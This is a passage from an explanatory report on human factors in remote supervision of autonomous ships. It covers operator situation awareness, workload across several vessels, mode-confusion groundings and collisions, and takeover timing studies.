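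Remote operators also receive information from the ship after a delay. Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that a lag of more than about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres, and the researchers saw a connection drop during one of their ROC visits. Delays can also differ between instruments. If the camera picture is three seconds old and the radar picture one second old, a fast boat appears in two places. An officer looking out of a window doesn't have to reconcile such mismatched data, but *Multi-vessel Monitoring* (Murai, 2026) lists the ability to do so among the skills that remote operators need.

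### What a control room can put back

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tried to restore these cues with a workstation called Prometheus, which they developed over seven rounds of design, starting with a single screen in a van. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*, the final version surrounds the operator with a 225-degree panorama, plays sound from the direction it came from and gives feedback through touch. The team tested it on a small experimental ferry and reported much better situation awareness and a lower mental load. The cluster, an industry network, gives no figures, and controlling one small ferry remotely is very different from supervising several cargo ships. Still, the design addresses the cues that operators lose when they leave the bridge. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) adds that the prototype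 gives priority to the camera view and shows which mode is active and who has authority.

Putting more information on screens doesn't guarantee that operators will find it. In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues used a modified version of the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT) to study this. In standard SAGAT, the experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, questions the operator about the situation and scores the answers. The researchers instead froze the simulation at chosen moments and asked operators what information they wanted and what they planned to do. They also tracked the operators' eye movements.

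The simulated vessel was a 16.5-metre experimental ship following 11 waypoints on autopilot. The remote system broke down twice, between waypoints 2 and 3 and between 8 and 9. After the first breakdown, the operator had to steer by hand until the forward view came back. Only three people took part, all from the institute that owns the simulator. One held a ship officer's licence and had used the simulator hundreds of times. The other two held boat licences and had little experience of real ships.

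| Operator and phase | Forward view | Chart | Ship data | Control panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat licence (A), first phase | 30% | 34% | 32% | 4% |
| Boat licence (A), second phase | 26% | 52% | 22% | 0% |
| Officer's licence, first phase | 92% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Officer's licence, second phase | 79% | 12% | 8% | 1% |
| Boat licence (B), first phase | 72% | 15% | 13% | 0% |
| Boat licence (B), second phase | 73% | 22% | 5% | 0% |

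*Share of gaze time on each display, from Kawashima and colleagues.*

Two of the three operators spent most of their time on the forward view, as a person on a bridge would. All three looked at the chart more in the second phase, perhaps because they had learned that the view could disappear. The chart screen was too far from the operator, the information was spread across three displays, and nothing showed the sea behind the ship, so an overtaking vessel would have been easy to miss. Operators' comments also suggested that the joystick was hard to use because it gave so little physical feedback.

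The study had only three participants, so its percentages can't be generalized to other operators. Because the team replaced scored questions with interviews, the study shows what people looked for but not how accurately they understood the situation. More usefully, the journal version, *Analysis of the Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operators in an Emergency* (Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues, 2023), reports that the interview answers matched what the operators did and looked at, so designers can learn something by interviewing operators.

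A simpler approach is to copy the bridge. New Atlas reported a trial in which a centre some 600 km away supervised the Estelle, a 12-metre passenger ferry in Stockholm, using a duplicate of the ferry's bridge system. With familiar instruments, an experienced officer has less to relearn. But Man and colleagues concluded from their own trials that a shore centre should not mimic the bridge, because instruments on board supplement what the officer can already see and feel of the ship, while a copy on shore provides only the instruments.

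### From steering to supervising

The classic account of the other change, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Those tend to be the hardest tasks, and the automation removes the practice and knowledge needed to do them.

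Watchkeepers who only supervise may lose manual skill. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This timing fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored for a year may behave like a novice. On a ship, that could mean putting the rudder over too late, turning too far and then swinging back. The operator also has to work out whether the ship's odd response comes from a fault or a misjudged order. Lost skill matters all the more because people usually take over when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual.

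Mental skills fade too. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a system behaves largely by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of supervisors was relying on skills from manual work that later generations would not have.

Kato (2026), in *Monitoring of One Vessel*, put 16 certified officers through collision-avoidance exercises in a Japanese remote operations centre simulator and asked them what remote operators need to know. They considered seagoing experience essential, both for the operator who monitors the ship and for the senior operator who decides on avoiding action. Kato suggests that the senior operator may need more than five years of it to make up for the limited picture available ashore. These are opinions, not measurements of performance, and nine of the 16 were captains, who could be expected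 to value time at sea. But if the officers are right, moving watchkeepers ashore removes some of the jobs in which future operators would gain that experience.

Vigilance declines for a different reason. An officer who is steering has to look at the heading to choose the next rudder order, but nearly every look a supervisor takes confirms that nothing has happened, so the supervisor's attention drifts. Citing experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even keen observers stop watching a display effectively after roughly 30 minutes when almost nothing on it changes. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system fails.

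Supervisors also lack what Bainbridge called working storage, the operator's running sense of what the process is doing and what it will need next. Manual operators in the plants she described came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. A remote operator who answers an alarm on a ship last checked 40 minutes ago has to respond without it. Bainbridge also thought it was difficult to check a computer that decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account. The supervisor can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The MASS Code expects operators to verify the system's decisions, but they face the same limit.

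She suggested modest remedies: operators could take manual control for a short time on each shift or practise on a simulator, and automatic systems should fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, doubts that operators who have long since lost their ship-handling skills could manage fully manual control of a ship. He prefers to let them set a heading and speed or drag waypoints on a chart. This requires less precise timing, but the operator still has to know where the ship should go.

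These changes can also happen aboard the ship. Porathe points out that officers at sea often monitor an automatic voyage already, because the electronic chart, satellite positioning and autopilot keep the ship on its route and clear of rocks. Officers still avoid other ships manually, which keeps them involved, but a collision avoidance system takes over that work too. *Maritime malaise* (Linington, 2019) reported a warning from French maritime doctors that automation was turning crews into "machine minders" and could reduce their attention and vigilance. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* considers a design in which a reduced crew aboard need not monitor the ship until it calls on them. Such a crew member would feel the ship's motion but might still know less about the traffic than an attentive operator ashore.

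### Six ships per operator: the MUNIN trials

The European Union's MUNIN project (2012–2015) combined the two changes. It designed a crewless bulk carrier for ocean voyages and a shore centre to look after about 100 such ships. Under its staffing plan, each group of 30 ships would have five operators with six ships each, a relief operator with a spare workstation, a supervisor, an engineer and a captain.

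The figure of six came from having each operator spend ten minutes of every hour virtually aboard each ship, checking key data (Porathe, 2022, *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*). Porathe, who led the design of the centre, now jokes that he would assign five ships and use the remaining ten minutes for a coffee break. The plan was only for open ocean with little traffic, and operators would have fewer ships in busier waters. Even so, operators would depend entirely on alarms for the 50 minutes between visits to each ship, long enough for it to cover 10 nautical miles at 12 knots.

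Man and colleagues tested a prototype with four master mariners and a ship's engineer. Over two days, they worked through two engine faults, heavy weather, a ship that failed to give way and a port approach. Most of them took turns as operator and captain. The operator's workstation had six dashboards, one per ship, each with nine panels that showed a green, yellow or red flag. The operator therefore had 54 flags to monitor, as well as the chart, the weather and the steering display.

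Operators had trouble with alarms from the start. Some alarms never came, and others came too late for operators to respond calmly. One operator missed an on-screen alarm while busy with other tasks. A participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it." Operators struggled to check what an alarm meant without seeing or hearing the ship, and some had little sense of how urgent the problem was.

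The chain of command made things worse. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could handle the other ship alone and later admitted, "I called the captain late." The captain, who was supposed to make the final decision, became the weakest link in the team because he had to learn the whole situation from the operator and the screens. On a ship, he may at least have noticed the sound of the engine change.

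The trials used five people with about two hours of preparation and unfinished software, so they can't show how often such failures would happen. They also had no conventional bridge for comparison. Some of the late alarms may have been faults of the prototype. The delay in calling the captain is harder to dismiss, because it came from the division of work. The operator had no rule for when to ask for help, and the person with the most authority had the least information. The researchers recommended that alarms ashore be more proactive than those on a bridge and show how a problem is developing. An operator who sees oil pressure falling towards its limit can prepare, whereas a red flag appears only after the pressure has passed the limit.

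Current workplaces still have many of the same problems. One ROC that Man and Persson visited had up to 13 screens per workstation. Engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because of faulty battery sensors. Engineers on another described blackouts that set off hundreds of alarms at once. An operator who depends on alarms to know which ship to look at would face these alarm problems from every ship in the fleet. Man and Persson work for ABB, which sells ship automation, so they had little reason to exaggerate. However, many of their participants were describing what they expected of future ROCs, not what they had experienced.

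### Why one operator per ship rarely pays

One ROC operator told Man and Persson that the business model depends largely on reducing the crew aboard, who account for an estimated 50 to 60 percent of operating costs on short routes. Moving the same work ashore does not by itself reduce it. If a ship needs one navigator on watch around the clock, three officers on board can cover this by working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Covering the same 168 hours a week from ashore takes 4.2 people on 40-hour contracts. Leaving holidays aside in both cases, having one operator on watch per ship would require more watchkeepers than before, plus a control room and a data link.

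With three ships per operator, the figure falls to 1.4 people per ship, and with six it falls to 0.7. Support staff reduce the gain. MUNIN's nine posts for 30 ships would require about 1.3 people per ship if staffed around the clock. That is still less than half the three officers on board, not counting the rest of the crew.

Savings can also come from the ship itself. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of MUNIN estimated that the crewless bulk carrier would be worth 7 million US dollars more than a conventional one in expected present value over 25 years. Part of this came from lower personnel costs, but it also depended on design changes that become possible when nobody lives aboard, and on running engines on heavy fuel oil without engineers, which is an unsolved problem. A short-sea ferry that has to keep its crew gets neither the personnel savings nor the design changes. Participants in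 Man and Persson's study said that current crewing requirements undermine the main economic reason for a ROC.

The pressure to add ships is therefore strong. *Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries* (Park, Johnsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Estelle's launch in Stockholm has increased demand for a ROC that manages several ferries with fewer supervisors. One ferry operator in Man and Persson's study envisaged two navigators and an engineer for four to six vessels. Workboat365 reported that Massterly has already moved from supervising one vessel to three, though with crews still aboard.

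### When several ships need attention at once

Average workload is a poor guide to how many ships one person can supervise. What matters is how often two of them need the operator at the same moment. If each of *n* ships needs full attention for a fraction *p* of the time, and the ships' needs are independent, the chance that at least two need it at once is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose each ship needs an operator's full attention 10% of the time. With three ships, two or more would need attention at once 3% of the time. With six ships, this would rise to 11%, even though the average workload would be only 60% of what one operator can handle.

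Real demand is also uneven. Suppose the same ships spend one hour in six in busy coastal waters, where each needs attention 40% of the time, and five quiet hours in which each needs it 4% of the time. The average is still 10%. If the ships reach busy waters at different times, the peaks spread out. If they arrive together, this happens:

| Ships per operator | Two or more need attention: quiet hour | Two or more need attention: busy hour |
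|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 35% |
| 6 | 2% | 77% |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar figures. Ships often meet traffic at the same time, because ferries keep to the same timetable, coastal ships wait for the same tide and fishing boats leave harbour at the same hour. Even the busy-hour column is optimistic, because it assumes the ships' problems are independent within the hour. A fog bank, a failed data link or a defect in shared software can affect every ship in the same minute.

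Porathe proposes scheduling the peaks in workload so that each operator has a mix of port entries and open-sea passages, with fewer ships in difficult waters. This works for peaks that a timetable can predict, but fog requires spare operators. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remotely controlled road vehicles, quotes the question of how many extra operators are needed, possibly as many as N − 1, when one of N vehicles requires a takeover. At one ROC that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator watches the rest of the fleet when a colleague is busy with a critical event. Participants thought this could prove fragile with more ships. The backup also starts without knowing the ships, so Bainbridge's working storage problem recurs for each ship they take on.

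A serious emergency on one ferry can occupy an operator completely, leaving no attention for any others. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* describes an exercise in which a simulated ROC operator faced a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost connection on a single ferry, and had trouble coordinating with rescuers and passengers.

Switching between ships can also cause errors. Mariners and experts in Man and Persson's study worried about "carryover", in which an operator applies something true of one ship to another. For instance, an operator who has just been supervising a ship with a clear starboard side might approve a starboard turn for another ship that has a ferry on that side.

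There is little direct evidence on how many ships one person can supervise. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a controlled study in which operators performed worse with three vessels than with one. Murai had a captain watch recorded voyages of four vessels at once while sensors tracked eye movements and heart activity. The captain's gaze depended on how congested the waters were, but mental workload remained stable. This offers only limited reassurance, because the captain did not have to carry out decisions or save a ship. Murai also concluded that the job requires experience of the ship and the sea area.

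### Does shore work free people for judgement?

Companies that run ROCs make a reasonable case for them. Haagensen, of Ocean Infinity, argues that automating repetitive tasks gives people more capacity for operational judgement and problem solving. Specialists ashore can help several vessels without travelling. *Leveraging Maritime Automation for Port Maintenance* (2025) adds that regular hours and flexible shifts make the work more attractive to young people. Operators who sleep at home may well also have better judgement than officers who are four months into a contract.

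The argument is strongest for work that can wait. Ocean Infinity's examples include checking survey data, which a specialist can do just as well after taking a few minutes to catch up. Some of the chief engineer's monitoring, which Massterly is moving ashore, can also wait.

In collision avoidance, good judgement depends on knowing the situation, and officers get to know it by doing the routine work. An officer who has plotted a fishing fleet for half an hour has a fair idea of which boat is likely to turn. If software does the plotting, the officer has more free time but knows less about the situation. Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

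The business case also counts the operator's freed time twice, as a way to improve judgement and as a way to save money. If automation frees 50 minutes of an operator's hour, the company can leave that time for thinking about one ship, which improves judgement, or fill it with five more ships, which saves money, but not both. Haagensen gives no figures on how operators perform as their fleets grow, but he concedes that remote work is "a more demanding" way of operating, and that a small team can oversee several vessels only if the data, processes and decision-making support it.

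## What happens when crews misread the automation?

Mode confusion is a person's false belief about which control mode is active or who has control. It can affect someone who is alert and watching the screens, because they interpret everything they see according to that belief. Official investigators have reconstructed three such accidents on ships with full crews and fairly simple automation.

### Royal Majesty: an estimate that looked like a satellite position

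The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. Its autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver, and corrected for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known point, its heading and its speed. The estimate left out the ship's sideways drift, so the autopilot stopped correcting for it.

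Wind and sea pushed the ship west. At 22:25 the next day, it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket with 1,509 people aboard, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) states that the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, although the times it lists give about 33½. The position error grew by only about half a mile an hour, so the ship never appeared to jump on the chart.

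The receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second, then showing the abbreviations SOL (no valid satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning) in small characters. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, and the installer had not connected an external alarm. The watch officers all knew what the abbreviations meant, but none of them noticed the letters, even though they read positions off the same small screen every hour to plot on the paper chart.

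The crew had come to rely on a louder alarm, which the autopilot sounded when its own dead-reckoning position differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. On earlier voyages, this alarm had usually gone off when the GPS signal failed. This time, both positions came from dead reckoning with the same compass and speed data, so the two wrong positions were almost identical and the alarm did not sound.

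The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not check the marker. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that connected equipment would check the marker. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank or frozen positions instead.

The crew's own checks were not independent either, because the hourly positions on the paper chart came from the GPS receiver and so always matched the electronic map. Loran-C, a separate radio positioning system, gave the correct position at the grounding site, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two.

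As the ship neared land, the officers interpreted the evidence to fit the map. The chief officer expected a buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes and saw a radar echo in the right place at the right time. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected, and glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the master that he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights high above the horizon and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports but did nothing. The depth alarm might have given 40 minutes' warning, but somebody had left it on its harbour setting of zero.

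The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their inadequate training, the equipment's poor design and the second officer's failure to act. It recommended that integrated bridge systems compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew when the positions differ, and that critical alarms continue until someone silences them. It also called for formal training and for an analysis of how each complete installation could fail. Such an analysis might have exposed the mismatch between the two manufacturers' equipment.

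STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that never failed, and suggested automating the overseeing as the next step. The 200-metre alarm already automated a small part of it, and the officers had stopped checking for themselves.

### John S. McCain: steering at the wrong console

On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. At 5:19 a.m., the commanding officer noticed that the helmsman was struggling to control both the steering and the engines, and ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the throttles while the helmsman kept the steering. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the sailors accidentally moved the steering to the lee helmsman's console too. They also unlinked the port and starboard throttles, which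 allowed them to be at different settings.

When the helmsman's controls no longer moved the rudder, the helmsman wrongly concluded that the steering had failed. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that steering was available throughout. The uneven thrust began to turn the ship, and then a brief but significant order to port came from after steering, a backup steering position near the stern. This emergency response to a fault that did not exist helped turn the destroyer into the tanker's path. The ships collided at 5:24, killing ten sailors and injuring 48.

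The false belief lasted less than five minutes before the collision, but the destroyer could have cleared the tanker until about half a minute before impact, according to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided*. Some watchkeepers did not realise a collision was coming until it happened. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, which covered Singapore's separate investigation, reported that the tanker's officers saw the destroyer turn but assumed it would pass safely ahead.

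The mistake was possible because the steering system was in backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard and let one station take the steering without the other's agreement. Singapore's investigators noted that several sailors on watch came from another warship with "significantly different" steering controls.

NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The crew also failed to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, which included warning nearby ships. One of the board's seven recommendations, listed in Maritime Professional's *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision*, was for permanent guidance telling destroyers with this bridge system to use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency. The MASS Code addresses the same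 confusion by providing that displays should clearly show which station has control.

### Manawanui: an autopilot left on near a reef

On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand navy's survey ship HMNZS Manawanui was mapping uncharted water near a reef off Samoa. It steered with two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to push a ship in any direction. Both thrusters swivelled when the crew steered by hand, but under autopilot the port thruster pointed straight ahead and only the starboard one steered. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* used this difference to determine which mode was active from the ship's recorder.

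| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns onto a heading of 340°, towards the reef, under manual control |
| 18:13:08 | The autopilot is on and holds 340° |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch tries to turn to starboard, but the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern at 80% power |
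| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100%, but both thrusters are still pushing the ship ahead |
| 18:17:59 | The ship strikes the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengage the autopilot and regain control |

The officers believed the thruster controls had failed, the head of the navy said in remarks reported by DW. Their attempts to save the ship made matters worse. The autopilot kept the thrusters pointing ahead, and the ship accelerated from about 6 knots to nearly 11, apparently because of the extra power they applied. After the crew switched the autopilot off, the recorder picked up a voice saying, "it was in auto and I didn't realise."

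The bridge team had 3 minutes and 12 seconds between the first failed turn and the grounding. In that time, they could have seen that the thrusters were not pointing where the officer had ordered. They suspected a thruster failure, but they had actually left the ship in autopilot. The first step in their procedure for thruster failure was to take the ship out of autopilot, so following it would have corrected their mistake.

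The recorder data suggest how they lost track of the mode. Control had switched between manual and autopilot four times in about nine minutes. Twenty-eight seconds after the last change, the officer of the watch and the supervisor were discussing machinery breakdown drills. The officer later said a question from the supervisor had been a distraction. The supervisor had not completed all the thruster training and did not hold the navy's endorsement for this ship.

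The crew and passengers abandoned the ship, which later caught fire, capsized and sank. The court attributed the grounding to human error and found no evidence of a power, steering or control failure. That finding doesn't settle whether a better display would have made the active mode harder to miss. The court recommended that the navy review its risk management, including training, and how it manages orders and procedures.

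### What carries over to a control room

| Ship | What the machine was doing | What the crew believed | What could have revealed the error | How long the belief lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Steering by estimated positions | The positions came from satellites | The letters on the receiver, or Loran-C | About 33½ hours |
| John S. McCain | Taking steering orders from another console | The steering had failed | Checking which console had control | Less than 5 minutes before the collision |
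| Manawanui | Holding its heading on autopilot | The thrusters had failed | Comparing ordered and actual thruster angles, or switching to manual | At least 3 minutes before the grounding, and about 13 in all |

The false belief lasted much longer on the Royal Majesty because the officers were only monitoring. They gave the autopilot no order that could fail, so nothing on the console contradicted their belief. On the other two ships, people quickly noticed that their orders had no effect, but they blamed a breakdown.

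A remote operator could make both kinds of mistake. While supervising, the operator may go for hours without giving an order that would reveal which mode the ship is in. During a takeover, the operator may give orders that the ship does not follow. An officer on the Manawanui had to decide whether the cause was a fault or the wrong mode. An operator ashore also has to consider whether the order or the picture from the ship is delayed. Waiting a few seconds to find out is reasonable in open water, but near a reef it uses up time the operator needs to act.

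A remote operator would also have fewer independent clues that something was wrong. The Royal Majesty had lookouts who saw the red lights and the discoloured water, and the John S. McCain's crew could walk from one console to another. These advantages did not prevent either accident. But an operator whose screens depend on the same sensors as the navigation system could repeat the Royal Majesty's error with nobody on deck to report anything odd.

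We can learn much less from these accidents about collision avoidance systems that plan their own manoeuvres. On each of these ships, the crew could have corrected their belief by learning one fact, such as that the autopilot was on. An operator supervising an autonomous ship might know which mode is active and still not understand why the ship is about to turn to port. The three cases support displaying mode and control clearly, but they don't show whether explaining a planned manoeuvre would help.

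They also can't show how often mode confusion occurs, because official inquiries rarely cover crews who notice the mistake in time. All three accidents had other causes too, including poor training and, on the Royal Majesty, a false report to the master.

To investigate mode confusion on an uncrewed vessel, investigators would need records from both the ship and the remote operator's station. The ship's data could show which mode was active, as they did for the Manawanui, and the station's records could show what was on the operator's screens at the time. Without both, investigators could easily mistake an operator's confusion for a software fault, or the reverse.

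### The confusion that analysts expect ashore

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned a two-part study of such hazards from the classification society DNV GL. Part 2 of *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) covers three identical uncrewed ships supervised from shore by one bridge operator and one engine operator. Industry experts spent two days listing what could go wrong. The analysts then built a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident, in this case a collision, through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

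One of Øie and colleagues' main concerns was a failure that triggers no alarm, such as when the detection system misses a boat while the operator is looking at another ship. The operator still believes the automatic lookout is working, much as the Royal Majesty's officers trusted their GPS positions. Øie and colleagues recommended several types of sensor that work independently and can test themselves. They added that operators can make up for a detection failure only if they receive information that a person can interpret and the system can't, so a second copy of the system's own list of objects would not help.

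The analysts also expected operators to miss alarms or to have too little time to catch up on a ship's situation, as happened in the MUNIN trials.

The opposite mistake is to override a system that is working properly. In Part 1 of the study, which covers ships with a crew aboard and a bridge that is sometimes empty, Øie, Norstein and colleagues (2020) warn that mode confusion or distrust could lead people to do this. Suppose a ship has slowed to let a ferry pass, and an operator who thinks it has lost power orders more speed. The order would create the danger the system was avoiding. The same could happen in a ROC, where the operator has fewer ways to find out why the ship slowed.

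An operator supervising several ships may also confuse which ones are steering themselves. With one ship in manual mode and two steering themselves, the operator may give orders to a ship that will not follow them, as the crew of the Manawanui did. Worse, the operator may turn away from the ship in manual mode, believing that it is steering itself. None of the three accidents involved that mistake, because each crew had only one ship to think about. Part 2 recommends strict procedures for how many ships may be in manual mode at the same time.

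Some of the recommended safeguards could cause confusion. The analysts suggest a backup workstation in another location, an engine operator who can supervise navigation when the bridge operator is busy, and a button that puts the whole fleet into a fallback state. Each is useful if the ROC loses power or an operator falls ill. But a second workstation and a second operator also make it harder to tell which station or person has control, which was the problem on the John S. McCain. After someone presses the fleet-wide button, the operators would need to know which ships had reached a fallback state.

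These expert predictions from 2020 identify ways operators could go wrong, but not how often they would. The study also concludes that less reliable systems need more active supervision. That holds for failures of the machine itself, but the Royal Majesty shows that reliability can make supervision worse. Its GPS had worked so well for about three years that, according to the NTSB, the officers may have thought they did not need a second source of position information.

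## How much time and information does a safe change of control need?

The officers of the Manawanui had a little over three minutes between their first failed turn and hitting the reef, and they spent that time dealing with the wrong fault. The MASS Code calls for "ample time" before a person takes control but gives no figure. A single figure would probably not suit both an officer who has watched the traffic for an hour and one who is asleep. However, designers can break the change of control into steps, estimate how long each takes, and compare the total with the time the encounter allows.

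### Where three minutes go

Two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each close at half a nautical mile a minute, so an alert at 3 miles leaves 6 minutes to collision. The COLREGs call for early action without naming a distance. If one of the ships is autonomous and its owner wants any turn to begin by 1.5 miles, there are 3 minutes between the alert and the latest start of the turn. The times below are assumptions for a remote operator who is at the desk but has been looking at another ship.

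| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software recognises the risk of collision | Complete at 3 miles |
| Alert | An alarm sounds and the operator turns to the right screen | 15 seconds |
| Orient | The operator finds the ship's position, speed, mode and nearby traffic | 45 seconds |
| Understand | The operator sees that both ships should turn to starboard, and checks that nothing is in the way | 45 seconds |
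| Decide | The operator chooses how far to turn | 30 seconds |
| Command | The operator takes control and enters a new heading | 15 seconds |
| Ship responds | The rudder moves and the bow starts to swing | 15 seconds |

The total is 2 minutes 45 seconds, which leaves 15 seconds to spare. But real operators don't work through the steps in such a neat order. Someone who notices a fishing boat to starboard while choosing the turn has to go back and look at the traffic again.

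Small disturbances use up the margin quickly:

| Disturbance | Time added | Distance apart when the turn begins | Time left to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.63 miles | 3 min 15 s |
| The data link drops out | 20 seconds | 1.46 miles | 2 min 55 s |
| The operator answers another ship's alarm first | 1 minute | 1.13 miles | 2 min 15 s |
| The operator is away from the desk | 2 minutes | 0.63 miles | 1 min 15 s |

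A steady delay of about a second hardly matters here because the operator sends only one or two orders, though it can spoil a close manoeuvre by joystick. The second alarm probably adds more time than the table allows, since the operator returns to the first ship still thinking about the traffic around another.

In a takeover, the operator also has to detect the problem. There is no upper limit on how long this can take, because the operator may never notice it.

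The same arithmetic gives the distance at which the system has to raise the alarm:

alert distance = distance at which the turn must begin + closing speed × time needed

Porathe asks whether the time needed is "six seconds or six minutes". In this encounter, six seconds would allow an alert as late as 1.55 miles, while six minutes would require one at 4.5 miles. He answers that an officer already following events on the bridge may be ready in seconds, but someone busy with another ship is likely to need minutes. He therefore proposes "operator readiness levels", each with a maximum response time. The ship's software would adapt its behaviour to whichever level applied.

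To raise an alarm earlier, software has to predict further ahead, so it will be wrong more often. Operators will get more false alarms and still miss some real dangers. Small boats may not show up at all at 4.5 miles, in which case the company needs a more attentive operator or a slower ship.

### Twenty seconds or sixty

The most detailed measurements come from a simulator at NTNU in Trondheim. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people in two emergencies each, first a handover and then a takeover. The researchers varied the participants' background (gamer or navigator), how long they had been monitoring (5 or 30 minutes), how many vessels they had (one or three), how long they had to act (20 or 60 seconds), and whether they had a decision support system.

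Performance was worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. Longer monitoring made people more bored but only slightly affected their performance.

Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, analysed collision data from the same experiment. The vessel was a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal. The virtual ferry sailed at 3 knots among 7-metre boats doing about 5. When one boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat. The second boat hit the ferry unless the operator stepped in. At 5 knots, the second boat was about 50 metres away when the danger began in the 20-second version, and about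 150 metres away in the 60-second version.

What Veitch and colleagues call decision support appears in this analysis as a "pre-warning", an on-screen request to take over.

| Time available | Ferries supervised | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | One | 100% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | Three | 100% | 100% |

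*Share of operators who took control before the collision, from Cheng and colleagues.*

Averaging the conditions equally gives a rough size for each effect. Cutting the time from 60 seconds to 20 raised the share of late takeovers from zero to 38%. Moving from one ferry to three raised the share from 6% to 31%, as did removing the warning. All three effects were statistically significant (p < 0.0001 for time, 0.035 for the number of ferries and 0.007 for the warning). Monitoring time (p = 0.16) and experience (p = 0.99) were not significant.

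The second effect is partly due to traffic. People with one ferry had fewer than ten boats to watch, while those with three had fifteen, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more ferries from that of heavier traffic.

Taking control before a collision did not always leave enough distance from other boats. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if both boats were still farther away than the two vessels' combined length, about 15 metres. Using a statistical model, they estimated a 69% chance of an adequate takeover with 60 seconds and a 20% chance with 20 seconds. So even when everyone pressed the button before the collision, nearly a third did so with a boat already within about 15 metres.

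The ranking of the conditions is more useful than the exact percentages, which are too unreliable to use as error rates. If each participant did one run and the participants were spread evenly across the conditions, each cell of the table covers only four people, and the percentages work out to six late takeovers in total. But Cheng and colleagues also count ten sessions in which the collision came before the takeover and three in which it came after.

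The experiment also left out some of the ways supervision fails. The researchers told participants to keep monitoring the screens and made sure they could see and hear the takeover request. This was sensible for measuring reactions, but it excluded cases where the operator is looking elsewhere or has stepped out. Because the handover always came first, participants also knew by the time of the takeover that the system could get into trouble.

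Thirty minutes of monitoring is long enough to bore people, but it is a poor model of a real watch. The participants knew they were in an experiment and could expect something to happen. A remote operator may sit through a four-hour watch at night, then another the next day, and go weeks without a ship needing help. Over that time, the operator may lose skill and come to expect that nothing will go wrong, neither of which can happen in half an hour. The finding of minor effects is therefore weak support for long periods of passive monitoring.

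The result is unsettled even within the half hour. *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), the earlier version, reported that monitoring time affected performance in combination with time pressure, and that gamers had an advantage in some combinations. These combined effects rest on very few people, because the study had 32 participants and five factors.

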